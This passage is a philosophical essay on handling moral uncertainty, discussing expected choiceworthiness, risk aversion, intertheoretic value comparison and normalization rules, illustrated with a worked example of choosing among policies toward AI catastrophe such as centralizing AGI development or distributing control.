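Survival under permanent AI rule raises the same problem. Suppose one official thinks that only people's welfare matters. He thinks AI rulers are equally likely to treat people well, which he would value at 100 points, or so badly that survival would be worth no more than extinction. Another official is sure that people would live comfortably, but she has 50% credence that a life without self-government is worthless. Both give the outcome an expected value of 50 points. In the example, centralizing has an 18% chance of leading to this outcome, so the outcome adds 9 points to each official's total for centralizing.

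If moral doubt didn't count, the first official would still use 9 points, but the second would have to use either 18 or 0, depending on which moral view is true, and she doesn't know which one is. A third official might feel that the outcome could be nearly as good as freedom or nearly as bad as extinction, without being able to say why. It is hard to believe that she must analyse this feeling before she can have an opinion about the merger of AGI projects. The source of the doubt does affect whether it is worth waiting for more evidence, since research on AI could settle the first official's question but not the second's. It doesn't affect what to do if the decision can't wait.

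### Caution about risk

The argument shows that the same rule should apply to moral and factual uncertainty. It supports maximizing expected choiceworthiness only if maximizing expected value is the right rule for factual uncertainty, and the philosopher Lara Buchak has argued that a rational person may give extra weight to the worse possibilities. MacAskill and Ord are open to this view. They mainly claim that anyone who gives this extra weight under one kind of uncertainty should also give it under the other.

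In Buchak's theory, an option's value is its worst result plus each possible improvement, multiplied by a function of the probability of getting at least that much. A cautious person might square the probability, so that a 90% chance counts as 81%. In the illustrative example, every combination of an outcome and a view is worth 0, 10 or 100 points. Distributing control has a 91.5% chance of at least 10 points and an 83.5% chance of 100, with moral uncertainty included in these probabilities. Its cautious value is therefore 10 × 0.915² + 90 × 0.835², or about 71.1. The value is 70.7 for improving institutions and AI values, 68.9 for no action and 67.3 for centralizing control. This order is the same as before, although a different function could change it.

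This calculation ranks results on different views in a single order from worst to best, so it must compare levels of value across views, such as whether extinction is equally bad on all three, and not just differences in value. Being cautious about moral risk therefore requires more information than taking a plain average.

Ittay Nissan-Rozen argues that one cannot plausibly take moral and factual uncertainty into account at the same time. MacAskill and colleagues reply that his argument relies on a dominance principle, which someone unsure how risk-averse morality requires her to be should not find plausible. Dominance reasoning compares options separately in each possible state of the world, but under a risk-averse morality, it also matters how good and bad results are spread across the states. The difficulty doesn't arise in the example because all three views of AI catastrophe use a plain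 average over outcomes, so they don't differ on risk.

### The denial that moral uncertainty matters

Some philosophers reject the analogy altogether. They hold that what a person should do depends on the moral truth and on her beliefs about the facts, but not on her beliefs about morality. In *Running Risks Morally*, Weatherson (2014) contrasts two cooks. Carla is making a cake and reaches for a bottle that almost certainly contains sweetener but could contain arsenic. Martha is having steak and is almost sure, correctly, that eating meat is permissible. Weatherson thinks Carla does wrong if she uses the bottle, while Martha does nothing wrong. He admits this is not a particularly intuitive view.

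He supports it with a case about self-interest. Bob can walk home past an art gallery. He wouldn't enjoy the art, but he has slight credence in a theory on which appreciating beauty is part of a good life, even if one doesn't enjoy it. The theory is false and Bob goes straight home, which seems perfectly reasonable. MacAskill and colleagues reply that an hour of boredom counts against the gallery, so the rule could easily favour going home too. To remove that drawback, they imagine two equally long routes, one of which passes great architecture. They say Bob should then take that route, since it might do him some good and can't do him any harm.

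In the illustrative example, improving institutions and AI values compares with doing nothing in the same way. The two options are equal on the extinction and disempowerment views, and the policy is better on the potential view, so it is the better choice for anyone with any credence in the potential view. On Weatherson's account, if the extinction view is true, the decision-maker makes no mistake by doing nothing. That is hard to accept, because she thinks the policy might be much better and is sure that it is no worse.

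Weatherson's deeper worry is about motives. Following Michael Smith, he thinks good people care about honesty, justice and the welfare of others, and that caring about doing the right thing, whatever that turns out to be, is a kind of fetishism. Martha does not value the cow's interests enough to refuse the steak for the cow's sake, so she could refuse it only out of a desire to do the right thing. MacAskill and colleagues answer that a conscientious person can have both kinds of motive. They also point out that Weatherson allows people to avoid an act because it might be cowardly or might amount to free riding. Most doubts about AI catastrophe are similarly concrete. Someone who hesitates to centralize because it might sacrifice something precious in self-government is thinking about self-government rather than rightness in the abstract.

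Harman (2015), in *The Irrelevance of Moral Uncertainty*, argues against the idea that people should act on their moral credences. If they should, then someone certain of a false moral view should act on it. She would then be blameless for doing so, because people are to blame only for acting as they should not have acted given their state of mind. But Harman holds that false moral certainty is no excuse, a premise she defends without claiming to establish it. In her example, Bob has taught his son to drive and promised to teach his daughter. After hearing some conservative speeches, he has 10% credence that teaching a woman to drive is a grave wrong. If the wrong would be grave enough, the rule requires him to break his promise. Harman thinks he should teach his daughter anyway, and that his daughter could rightly resent him if he didn't.

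This is the most uncomfortable case for the rule. MacAskill and colleagues agree that certainty alone does not excuse anyone, and would excuse only a person who had done her best to consider the relevant facts and arguments. They also leave open whether the rule should use the credences a person has or the ones she ought to have. On the second version, Bob would need good grounds for his 10% credence, and a few speeches are hardly enough. Thoughtful people hold each of the three views on AI catastrophe after long reflection, so the decision-maker has better grounds for her doubts than Bob has for his.

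The principle that it is wrong to do anything that might be wrong when a safe alternative exists also faces a logical difficulty. If Martha accepted it, she could infer that eating steak is wrong, and would no longer be uncertain about it. Weatherson concludes that the principle is absurd, since it would turn every such doubt into certainty. Maximizing expected choiceworthiness avoids this problem because MacAskill and colleagues separate two senses of "should". In one sense, a person should do what the true moral view requires, and in the other she should do what is reasonable given her doubts about which view is true. The decision-maker can conclude that she should, in the second sense, distribute control, and still be no surer of the disempowerment view. She may also doubt the rule itself, and then be unsure how to handle that doubt. MacAskill and colleagues reply that human beings run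 out of such doubts after a few steps, and that any theory of rational choice faces the same regress.

Field, in *Recklessness and Uncertainty*, argues that the two kinds of doubt only seem to differ because of particular features of the examples. The standard "Act on the true view" also gives the decision-maker little help. It may be correct for judging her afterwards, but she can't follow it because she doesn't know which view is true.

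### Credences that vary with the context

The formula uses a single set of credences for all the options. *Accounting for Context* (Szabo and Modgil, 2025) examines what happens without that restriction. It suggests that an AI system weighing several ethical theories should trust a theory less when the system cannot apply it reliably. For example, a robot with little time and computing power should rely less on a theory that requires it to predict distant consequences. For each action, the model multiplies the initial credence in each theory by a number between 0 and 1, then rescales the results to add up to 1, so the credences can differ between actions within the same decision.

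They show that this can violate the weak Pareto principle, which requires that if every theory ranks one action above another, the overall ranking does too. Their example is a firefighting robot in a hospital in a country under blockade. It can save either the left room, which contains scarce insulin, or the right room, where a patient lies unconscious. The first theory, in which the robot has credence 0.6, values saving the left room at 1 and the right at 0. The second, with credence 0.4, values them at 4 and 3. Both theories favour the left room. Three of these four values come from calculations that the robot can't do well, so in each case the theory gets a factor of 0.1 for that action. The second theory's value for the right room comes from a simple rule to save lives, so the theory keeps a factor of 1 there.

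For the left room, the two factors are equal, so the credences stay at 0.6 and 0.4 and the score is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 4 = 2.2. For the right room, the credences become about 0.13 and 0.87, and the score is 0.13 × 0 + 0.87 × 3 = 2.61. The robot therefore goes to the right room, although both theories rank the left room higher.

Szabo and Modgil prove that the principle fails whenever two conditions hold together. The first condition is that if one theory gives action A a higher value than the same or another theory gives action B, then some set of credences ranks A above B. Maximizing expected choiceworthiness meets this condition. The second condition is that the context can change the initial credences into any others, separately for each action. If both actions are evaluated with the same credences, the principle cannot fail, because every theory then adds to the lead of the action that they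 all rank higher.

They do not regard the result as a fault. They compare it to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every group reverses when the groups are combined. In their account of admissions to the University of California, Berkeley, women had the higher admission rate in each department but the lower rate overall, because they applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants.

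The comparison explains the arithmetic but doesn't justify the robot's choice. That choice also depends on where the second theory's scale starts. Subtracting 3 from both of the theory's values leaves its preference and the size of the difference unchanged, yet the left room then scores 1 and the right room 0. Zero points therefore matter when credences differ between actions, whereas they don't under the ordinary rule. Much of what Szabo and Modgil want to capture is also doubt about consequences, which one can represent in the probabilities of the outcomes without changing the credences.

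The same mistake is easy to make with definitions of AI catastrophe. Suppose the decision-maker in the illustrative example uses her usual credences to score doing nothing at 82.98. Considering a policy of improving institutions and AI values then makes her think about the long-term future, so she scores that policy with credences of 40% in the extinction view, 38% in the disempowerment view and 22% in the potential view. The policy scores 0.40 × 95 + 0.38 × 85 + 0.22 × 35.5 = 78.11. She rejects it, although it is better than doing nothing on one view and equal on the other two. A foundation could make this mistake without noticing if separate teams scored technical and political projects using their own weights and the board compared the totals.

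Using different credences in separate decisions does not have this effect, as long as each decision uses one set for all its options. But one decision may then undermine another. Someone who gives most weight to extinction when she makes research grants, and to disempowerment when she lobbies legislators, could end up paying both to promote and to stop the merger of AGI projects.

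## Comparing how much is at stake on each view

The illustrative totals assume that a point is worth the same in all three columns. This assumption comes from scoring extinction as 0 and a near-best future as 100 on every view, and it does not follow from the views themselves. An intertheoretic comparison is a claim that a difference between options on one moral view is larger than, smaller than or equal to a difference on another. Jennifer Rose Carr's *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* likens averaging across views without such comparisons to averaging 9 inches with 14 degrees Celsius.

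### The arbitrary-unit argument

The numbers in each column show which gambles a person would accept if she were sure of that column's view. On the potential view, extinction, ordinary survival and a near-best future are worth 0, 10 and 100 points. Values of 0, 1 and 10, or of 0, 100 and 1,000, would represent the same choices, because multiplying all of a view's numbers by the same positive constant never changes which option it ranks best.

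Sceptics about intertheoretic comparison argue that if a view is nothing more than its ranking of gambles, the size of its unit is arbitrary, so it is meaningless to say that one view's unit is greater than, smaller than or equal to another's. MacAskill and colleagues call this the arbitrary-unit argument. Makins (2025), in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, distinguishes it from a second difficulty, that different moral views may measure different things. The arbitrary unit is a problem even when they measure the same thing, for example if two people both give priority to the worst off but disagree about how much.

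The effect on the illustrative example is large. Let *k* be the number of points on the other two views that equal one point on the potential view, as the table of gains originally gave it. With the usual credences, the scores are

- centralize AI development: −0.4 − 0.6*k*
- distribute control: 1.02 + 0.264*k*
- improve institutions and AI values: 1.08*k*

If the gap between extinction and a near-best future is the same size on all three views, *k* is 1. If instead the gap between extinction and ordinary survival is the same size on all three, ordinary survival must be worth 100 points on the potential view too. A near-best future is then worth 1,000 points, and *k* is 10.

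| Policy | Same gap from extinction to near-best future (*k* = 1) | Same gap from extinction to ordinary survival (*k* = 10) |
|---|---|---|
| No action | 0 | 0 |
| Centralize AI development | −1.0 | −6.4 |
| Distribute control | +1.28 | +3.66 |
| Improve institutions and AI values | +1.08 | +10.8 |

The decision-maker should distribute control in the first case and improve institutions and AI values in the second. The two policies tie when 1.08*k* = 1.02 + 0.264*k*, which gives *k* = 1.02 / 0.816 = 1.25. So she should switch policies if she thinks a point on the potential view is worth more than 1.25 times as much as a point on the others.

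Centralizing scores below zero for every positive *k*, but it too can come first if the extinction view is scaled up instead, so that one of its points is worth more than about 2.4 points on each of the other two views. Any of the three policies can therefore come first with the same probabilities and credences.

An anchor is a gap between two outcomes that one treats as equally large on every view. Some gaps can't serve as anchors. Moving from ordinary survival to a near-best future is worth 90 points on the potential view and nothing on the other two, and no rescaling can make those values equal. In the example, only the two gaps in the table can anchor all three views. Each of these gaps is already the same size on the extinction and disempowerment views, so the choice between them affects only the potential view.

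### The case for scepticism

MacAskill and colleagues count Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman, and perhaps Brian Hedden, among the philosophers who think choiceworthiness is never comparable across moral theories. John Broome thinks it almost never is. Besides the arbitrary unit, sceptics point to pairs of theories that are hard to compare even though they are very similar. Prioritarians, for instance, hold that a benefit matters more if it goes to someone badly off. There seems to be no principled way to decide whether they think benefits to the badly off matter more than utilitarians do, or that benefits to the well off matter less.

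Some utilitarians want to maximize total happiness, and others want to maximize average happiness. Hedden imagines a policy that would raise the world's population from 6 billion to 24 billion and halve average happiness. If a unit of total happiness counts the same as a unit of average happiness, a person should adopt the policy unless she is more than 99.9999999916% confident in the average view. Hedden finds this crazy, and he doubts that another exchange rate between the two units would help, because for a given drop in average happiness, the average view would dominate when the population increase was small and the total view would dominate when it was large.

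Such cases show at most that some pairs of theories are incomparable. Other comparisons seem easy. Most people would accept that killing an animal is much worse if animals have the same rights as humans than if they do not. It also makes sense to say that someone used to find stealing from big corporations mildly wrong and now finds it outrageous. Similarly, a permanent dictatorship seems a greater loss if self-government matters for its own sake than if only survival does.

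A sceptic can reply that Laura has only moved stealing further down her ranking of acts. MacAskill and colleagues answer that rankings alone can't explain why someone who thinks eating chicken is probably fine should still avoid it because it might be gravely wrong. This is a good answer for people who already accept that kind of caution, but it has less force against Gustafsson and Torpman, who think one should follow the theory one finds most credible. Still, if the arbitrary-unit argument were sound, it would rule out the easy comparisons as well as the hard ones, which is some reason to suspect that a moral view includes more than its ranking of gambles.

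### Anchoring on what the views share

The easiest comparisons are between views that differ on a single point. MacAskill and colleagues consider two utilitarian views that agree about human welfare. The first counts only humans, while the second also counts animals and values an animal's life at half a human's. A world with 100 humans and 800 animals is then worth 100 on the first view and 500 on the second. The natural comparison keeps the value of a human life the same on both views, so the second has more at stake. Scaling both views to the same range would instead make a human life worth only a fifth as much on the second view as on the first.

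Derek Shiller makes a similar suggestion in *The Moral Two Envelopes Problem and the Moral Weights Project* (2024). He imagines a person unsure whether only pleasure and pain matter or whether personal autonomy matters too. If pleasure matters for exactly the same reasons on both views, she can assume that it matters equally on both. She can then work out the value of autonomy from how much pleasure one should give up for it on the second view.

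The nested definitions of AI catastrophe at first seem ideal for this method, since each broader view adds something to the list of catastrophes. The extinction and disempowerment views differ only on whether survival without control is a catastrophe. If someone moves from the first view to the second and changes her mind about nothing else, a point should be worth the same on both.

The potential view is harder to put on a common scale with the others. If its values for the four outcomes are 0, 0, 10 and 100, it differs from the disempowerment view only in the value of ordinary survival, but if they are 0, 0, 100 and 1,000, it differs only in the value of the near-best future. Both sets of values rank gambles the same way, so the advice to change one thing and leave the rest alone fits both scales. Saying that extinction is equally bad on every view doesn't settle which scale to use, because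 one must still say whether to measure the loss from ordinary survival or from the best future.

Jacob Ross and Andrew Sepielli once suggested a general way to find differences in choiceworthiness that are equally large on two theories. In Sepielli's version, if two theories agree on the ratio between two differences (for example, that one is twice the other), we can treat each difference as equally large on both theories. MacAskill and colleagues show that this leads to a contradiction. In their example, Annie and Betty are both 16, and saving either would let her live to 25. Utilitarians and prioritarians agree that saving both girls rather than only Annie is as large an improvement as saving Annie rather than neither. For the utilitarian, each improvement is worth 9. If the prioritarian values a life at the square root of its length, each improvement is worth √25 − √16 = 1. On Sepielli's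 proposal, one prioritarian unit therefore equals nine utilitarian units.

Now suppose Annie and Betty both start at a well-being level of 64. The two improvements are still equal on both theories, and each is worth 9 to the utilitarian. But each is worth √73 − √64, or about 0.54, to the prioritarian, so one prioritarian unit equals about 16.5 utilitarian units. This conflicts with the exchange rate from the earlier case, and Sepielli has withdrawn the proposal.

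The three views of AI catastrophe fail the same test, because Sepielli's rule gives two different values of *k* for them. A coin flip between extinction and a near-best future is halfway between those outcomes on every view, so the rule makes the gap between them equally large on every view, and *k* is 1. But a coin flip between extinction and ordinary survival is also halfway between its outcomes on every view, so the rule makes that gap equally large too, and *k* is 10.

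Tarsney, in *Intertheoretic Value Comparison*, proposes a more modest approach, comparing theories only within classes that share common principles. As MacAskill and colleagues explain it, two theories that both value beauty agree, other things being equal, on how strong the reasons to promote it are. They test this on someone unsure among three theories. On the first, a unit of pleasure is worth a unit of knowledge; on the second, a unit of knowledge is worth a unit of beauty; and on the third, a unit of beauty is worth two units of pleasure. If each good had the same value on all three theories, a unit of pleasure would be worth two units of pleasure.

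Tarsney argues that a person who values a good more on one theory than on another needs some belief that explains the difference, and is irrational if she has none. MacAskill and colleagues think this assumes what a sceptic denies, which is that anyone must have such beliefs. Their objection is fair if the aim is to refute the sceptic, but asking what reasons two views share is still useful to someone who only wants a sensible unit of comparison.

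How much is at stake on the potential view depends on why someone holds it. One person might hold it because she is a total utilitarian, while a bounded utilitarian might hold the extinction view because she puts a low ceiling on value. Both care about people's welfare, and they may agree about how much the first few lives are worth. Each life after that adds less value for the bounded utilitarian than for the total utilitarian, so ordinary survival can't be worth more to the bounded utilitarian. If the bounded utilitarian values ordinary survival at 100 points, the total utilitarian values it at 100 or more, and *k* is at least 10.

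Someone else might hold the potential view because she thinks humanity's purpose is to develop its capacities. She may once have thought that any future in which people govern themselves fulfils that purpose, but now think that endless life at today's level is a failure. For her, the value of success has stayed the same while ordinary survival has lost nine tenths of its value, so *k* is 1. And someone who holds the extinction view because she values only humanity's continued existence, regardless of welfare, may share no reasons with the total utilitarian.

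### A third view as a bridge

When two views share no reasons, a third view that shares some with each may make them comparable. MacAskill and colleagues describe Abel, who is unsure whether only pleasure has value, only artistic and scientific accomplishment does, or both do. He has no doubt about how to weigh them if both have value. Abel can then assume that pleasure is worth the same on the first and third theories, and accomplishment the same on the second and third. The third theory's weighting then lets him compare the value of pleasure on the first theory with the value of accomplishment on the second.

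Survival and self-government may need a bridge of this kind if the extinction view values only survival and the disempowerment view values only self-government. A person can ask how she would weigh the two if both mattered. If self-government would add as much value as survival, the example's equal units are correct, and life under permanent AI rule would be half as good as life in control. If it would add only half as much, a point on the disempowerment view is worth half a point on the extinction view. With *k* = 1, distributing control then scores 0.52, while improving institutions and AI values still scores 1.08. Distributing control stays ahead only if self-government would add at least 87% as much value as survival.

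The decision-maker in the example has no credence in a view on which both matter, so she would have to rely on a judgement about a view she has ruled out. Most real people find that view more plausible than either extreme. A comparison may still be impossible, though. Abel's counterpart Beth is certain that pleasure and accomplishment would be incomparable if both had value, so she can reasonably conclude that the theories that value only one of them are incomparable too.

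### Amplified views and a universal scale

If *k* can be either 1 or 10, holding the potential view with low stakes must differ somehow from holding it with high stakes, although both versions rank every gamble the same way. MacAskill and colleagues call one theory an amplified version of another if both give the same ratios between differences but the first makes every difference larger.

Their main example is a woman who believes that the welfare of her friends and family matters more than that of strangers, and then comes to think that everyone's welfare matters equally. She may decide that special relationships add no value, so her family matters less than she thought. Or she may decide that she has a special relationship with everyone, so strangers matter more than she thought. Either way she arrives at a form of utilitarianism, and the two forms rank gambles identically but disagree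 about why it is good to save a life. They also call for different feelings, disappointment for the first and perhaps a sense of connection with strangers for the second. More is at stake on the second form, so it should count for more when she weighs utilitarianism against a rival theory.

The versions of the potential view differ in a similar way. If *k* is 1, someone who comes to accept the view should be dismayed that ordinary survival, the most likely future in the example, has only a tenth of the value she had assumed. If *k* is 10, ordinary survival is as good as she thought, and she should be awed at how much better the future could be.

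MacAskill and colleagues use an analogy from the philosophy of physics to explain what makes one version higher in stakes than the other. Some philosophers hold that facts about mass are ultimately about relations between objects, such as which of two is heavier. On this account, a world in which everything is twice as massive would be no different from ours, since all the relations would be the same. Others hold that each object has a mass of its own and that the relations follow from these masses, so the two worlds differ. MacAskill and colleagues adapt an account of this second kind by Brent Mundy. They suggest that options have degrees of choiceworthiness in themselves, which form a universal scale. The potential views with *k* = 10 and *k* = 1 then ascribe different amounts of the same property to options.

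This answers the arbitrary-unit argument but requires believing in such properties. MacAskill and colleagues think this is a small further commitment for anyone who already believes in moral facts, and accept that a person who doubts the properties may find some theories incomparable. A more practical limitation is that there is no way to measure positions on the scale directly. They say that one should decide how much credence to put in each amplification by the ordinary methods of ethics, using intuitions about cases and theoretical arguments, and change one's earlier beliefs no more than the new arguments require. That would exclude a version of the potential view on which a point is worth a million ordinary ones for no particular reason. It doesn't settle whether a point is worth 1 or 10 ordinary ones, since each answer preserves something that the decision-maker may have believed before.

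### Reading the unit from choices or desires

Ross has also suggested that how the stakes compare between theories depends on what it is appropriate to do when one is unsure between them, not the other way round. Stefan Riedener and Broome have endorsed this constructivist account. Suppose a person has 10% credence in a theory that favours one option and 90% in a theory that favours another. If it is appropriate to follow the first theory, then the difference in choiceworthiness between the options must be at least nine times as large on that theory as on the second.

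Suppose the decision-maker in the example were unsure only between the disempowerment and potential views. She could ask how much credence in the potential view would justify choosing to improve institutions and AI values over distributing control. If the answer is 37%, *k* is 1, and if it is about 5.6%, *k* is 10. MacAskill and colleagues object that this gets the explanation backwards, because how much is at stake on each view explains which choice is appropriate. In their example, Kate has 80% credence in common-sense views about spending money and 20% in Peter Singer's view that she has strong obligations to relieve extreme poverty. It seems appropriate for her to donate, but only because it is already clear that more is at stake on Singer's view. The objection is convincing in Kate's case. Where the stakes are unclear, as with the potential view, judgements about particular choices can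 at least help a person find out how much she thinks is at stake.

Makins compares one person's desires rather than comparing theories. The person imagines that each moral view in turn is true and asks how much she would then want each option. An option's expected desirability is the average of these desires, weighted by her credence in each view. The numbers share a unit because they all measure the strength of her desires. She would prefer improving institutions and AI values to distributing control if the potential view were true, and the reverse if the disempowerment view were true. With the extinction and disempowerment columns as they stand, she should improve institutions and AI values if the first preference would be more than about 2.1 times as strong as the second.

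Richard Bradley argues that one cannot meaningfully compare desires under different suppositions, because a supposition is a standpoint from which one evaluates things. Makins replies that people make such comparisons all the time, for example when they find a trip to the beach more attractive if it is sunny than if it rains. He seems right that the comparison makes sense, but his method is for working out how a person can get what she wants, rather than for comparing moral stakes, and he allows that she may care less about morality than she should. Someone who wants only to do what is right would want each option in proportion to its choiceworthiness, so she would still have to judge how much is at stake on each view. The method is also awkward for a government or a foundation, which has to act for many people with different desires.

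### When a view gives no precise numbers

Carr calls the lack of a common unit the "easy" problem of intertheoretic comparison, because it has several promising solutions. The hard problem is that some moral theories may rank options without giving the distances between them, and one cannot average ranks. Carr doubts that a sensible theory could contain nothing but a ranking. Such a theory might rank donating $5,000 to a malaria charity above donating $4,999, and both above bombing a school, but it could not imply that the bombing is much worse than either donation. More plausibly, a theory gives rough information about distances, which one can represent with a range of numbers. No number in the range would be the true one, just as no single latitude is the latitude of Chile, so the range would not express doubt about which number is true.

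The potential view may well be like this. If the decision-maker thinks it has no exact *k* but that every value from 1 to 10 is acceptable, she can rule out two of her four options. For all of these values, doing nothing is worse than distributing control and worse than improving institutions and AI values, and centralizing control is worse still. Neither of the two remaining options is better than the other for every acceptable *k*. Carr acknowledges that decision rules for imprecise values can permit a great deal.

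In an earlier paper, Carr proposed doing without theories. A person would spread her credence directly over the possible values of her options, so she would never need to compare one theory with another. Aboodi (2022), in *Normative Uncertainty Without Unjustified Value Comparison*, replies that this helps only if she has a good reason to state all those values in the same unit. One of his two examples is Extani, who is unsure whether to eat fish and can't decide between the theories of W. D. Ross and Peter Singer. Even if Extani found that each philosopher had written down a list of values, he would have no reason to think the lists used the same unit.

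Inti's doubt comes from her own conflicting intuitions. Assuming first that animal suffering is negligible, she values eating the fish at 1 and avoiding it at −1. She then assumes that animal suffering matters as much as human suffering. Eating the fish falls to −6, but avoiding it stays at −1 because missing the meal is just as frustrating. If she gives the two assumptions equal credence, eating the fish averages −2.5 and avoiding it averages −1. Inti knows that both sets of values use the same unit because she built them herself.

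A committee that took the extinction view from one author and the potential view from another would be in Extani's position. The decision-maker can be in Inti's position if her three views come from her own reflections and she holds something fixed as she moves between them. She might fix the value of ten billion people leading ordinary, self-governing lives and ask what else each view adds or removes.

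### Uncertainty about the unit and the two-envelopes problem

Suppose that, after considering all of this, the decision-maker has 90% credence that *k* is 1 and 10% credence that it is 10. It seems natural to average the two values. A point on the potential view is then worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9 points on the extinction view. This is above the switching point of 1.25, so she should improve institutions and AI values, which scores 2.05, rather than distribute control, which scores 1.52.

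She could equally well measure in points on the potential view. A point on either of the other views is then worth 1 with 90% credence and 0.1 with 10%, or 0.91 on average. Distributing control scores 1.02 × 0.91 + 0.264 = 1.19, and improving institutions and AI values scores 1.08, so she should now distribute control. This is equivalent to using a *k* of 1 / 0.91, or about 1.1. Her beliefs about *k* seem to be the same in both calculations, but the choice of unit changes which option scores higher whenever her credence in the higher value of *k* is between about 3% and 22%.

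The conflict resembles an old puzzle in which one envelope contains twice as much money as another, and you pick one at random. The other envelope is equally likely to contain half as much as yours or twice as much, so it seems to contain 25% more on average, and it seems you should switch. But if you had picked the other envelope, the same reasoning would have led you to switch.

Ackermans (2025) traces the versions of the paradox to three kinds of error: formal mistakes such as equivocation, ignoring that a unit of measurement is uncertain or variable, and invalid decision rules. To see the second, suppose the envelopes contain £10 and £20. Switching either gains or loses £10, so on average it makes no difference. The argument for switching measures the gain and the loss in multiples of "the amount in my envelope", which is £10 when you gain and £20 when you lose.

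Brian Tomasik describes the moral version in Reducing Suffering's *Two Envelopes Problem for Brain Size and Moral Uncertainty*. He imagines a choice between sparing two elephants or one human from pain. He gives equal probability to two views, that every animal counts the same and that an animal's weight is proportional to its number of neurons. He assumes an elephant has a quarter as many neurons as a human. Helping the elephants is then twice as good as helping the human on the first view and half as good on the second. Helping the elephants has the higher expected value by 1.25 to 1 when measured in human units, but helping the human has the higher expected value by the same ratio when measured in elephant units.

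Tomasik also quotes an example by the blogger AlexMennen in which the outcomes A, B and C parallel extinction, ordinary survival and a near-best future. A person prefers B to A and C to B, and thinks it equally likely that the gap from A to C is twice or ten times the gap from A to B. She must choose between B for certain and a gamble with a 20% chance of C and an 80% chance of A. If A is worth 0 and B is worth 1 on both hypotheses, the gamble has the higher expected value, 1.2 to 1. If A is worth 0 and C is worth 1 on both, B has the higher expected value, 0.3 to 0.2.

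When the uncertainty is about facts, the puzzle has a solution. Suppose we measure happiness by the activity of certain brain cells, know that a human scores 1, and think two elephants together are equally likely to score ½ or 2. The elephants' expected score is then 1.25, so it is right to favour them. There is a reason to use human units here, because only the elephants' score is in doubt.

A ratio between two quantities doesn't show which of them is uncertain. In Shiller's example, we think one charity is five times as effective as another, and then an oracle reveals that it is ten times as effective. We could raise our estimate of the first charity or lower our estimate of the second, and the oracle hasn't told us which to do. The decision-maker's 90% and 10% are incomplete in the same way. If she is unsure how much is at stake if the potential view is true, she should keep the other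 views fixed and use 1.9. If she is unsure how much is at stake if it is false, she should keep the potential view fixed and use 1.1.

On the universal scale, these are two different states of mind. In the first, she splits her 12% credence in the potential view into 10.8% in a version with ordinary stakes and 1.2% in a version with tenfold stakes. In the second, she splits her credence in each of the other two views between a version with ordinary stakes and one with a tenth of those stakes. MacAskill and colleagues' advice to spread credence over amplifications therefore removes the contradiction, provided that she can say which views have uncertain stakes. If she can't, averaging the logarithm of *k* would give the same result in either unit, but nothing in the case for maximizing expected choiceworthiness supports averaging logarithms, and the result, about 1.26, is almost exactly the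 switching point.

One option is to keep fixed what people know best. *Solution to the two envelopes problem for moral weights* argues for measuring the welfare of animals, aliens and artificial systems against human welfare, because we understand the value of welfare through our own experience of it. Aliens who reasoned the same way would use their own welfare as the unit, and each side might conclude that the other mattered more. This is strange but perhaps not contradictory, since the two sides have different evidence.

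By analogy, the decision-maker knows what ordinary human lives are like but has only a faint idea of a near-best future, so she might keep the value of ordinary survival fixed on all three views. She would then be certain that *k* is 10, unless she also thinks that people may overrate ordinary life. The argument from experience is also weaker here than it is for animals. How much an elephant feels may be a question of fact, but a person could know everything about ordinary life and still not know whether a future at today's level would be a success or a failure, because that is a question of value.

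Reducing Suffering concludes that the moral version has no solution, because there is no right way to put different moral views on one scale. Tomasik prefers to imagine a parliament in his head, where factions for the different views bargain and divide his resources among their favourite projects. A foundation could do something similar by funding work on both distributed control and better institutions. A government that has to approve or reject a merger of AGI projects can't divide its decision this way.

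## Variance voting and other statistical normalizations

Suppose the decision-maker in the illustrative example concludes that nothing determines how a point on one view compares with a point on another. She can't average three columns in three different units, but she still has to choose a policy. A statistical normalization rescales each view's numbers until some statistic, such as the gap between the best and worst options, is the same for every view. She can then take the credence-weighted average as before. Unlike an anchor, which depends on what the views value, a statistical normalization depends only on how each view's numbers are spread out.

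The aim is to give every view "equal say", so that its influence depends on how credible it is and not on an arbitrary choice of unit. MacAskill and colleagues show how easily that choice can favour one view. If we equate the stakes of total and average utilitarianism in a world with one inhabitant, the total view determines the answer to almost every question about population. The average view does so if we instead equate them in worlds with 10¹⁰⁰ people.

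The philosopher Andrew Sepielli objects that one can be unfair to a person but not to a theory. How serious this objection is depends on what the rule is for. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, describe three uses. The rule could be a claim about how the stakes on different views really compare. It could replace the true comparison, for example to stop a view with enormous stakes from settling every decision. Or it could put views on a common scale when no true comparison exists. MacAskill and colleagues recommend it only for the third use, where Sepielli's objection is weakest. If there is no fact about how the stakes compare, the decision-maker has to pick some unit, and it is reasonable to pick one that favours no view.

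### Four rules

Ted Lockhart proposed scaling views so that their best available options all get the same score, and their worst available options all get the same score. This range rule, which he called the Principle of Equity among Moral Theories, divides each view's numbers by the difference between its scores for the best and worst options. Lockhart compared it to counting every qualified voter's vote equally, however strongly the voters feel.

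The economist Amartya Sen had already argued that other rules look just as fair. One could set the worst option at 0 and make all the scores add up to 1. For a fixed number of options, this is the same as equalizing the distance between the mean and the worst option, a rule known as mean-min. Sepielli asked why one should not equalize the distance between the best option and the mean, which is the max-mean rule. Variance voting equalizes the variance, the average squared distance of the scores from their mean, by dividing each view's scores by their standard deviation, the square root of the variance. All four rules leave a view unchanged if it ranks every option equally.

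In the example, the four policies' gains on the extinction view (0, 3, −1 and 0) have a mean of 0.5. The squared distances from the mean are 0.25, 6.25, 2.25 and 0.25, which average 2.25, so the standard deviation is 1.5. The standard deviation is 3.19 on the disempowerment view and 5.03 on the potential view. Dividing each view's gains by its standard deviation and weighting by credence gives the following scores relative to no action, with totals calculated before rounding.

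| Policy | Extinction view | Disempowerment view | Potential view | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centralize AI development | 0.50 × 3 / 1.5 = +1.000 | 0.38 × (−5) / 3.19 = −0.595 | 0.12 × (−5) / 5.03 = −0.119 | +0.285 |
| Distribute control | 0.50 × (−1) / 1.5 = −0.333 | 0.38 × 4 / 3.19 = +0.476 | 0.12 × 2.2 / 5.03 = +0.052 | +0.195 |
| Improve institutions and AI values | 0 | 0 | 0.12 × 9 / 5.03 = +0.215 | +0.215 |

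Centralizing ranks first, although it ranked below doing nothing when a point had the same worth on every view. It rises because the policies differ little on the extinction view, where the best and worst are 4 points apart, compared with 9 on the disempowerment view and 14 on the potential view. Equalizing the variance magnifies these small differences, so one point on the extinction view counts as much as 2.1 points on the disempowerment view or 3.4 on the potential view.

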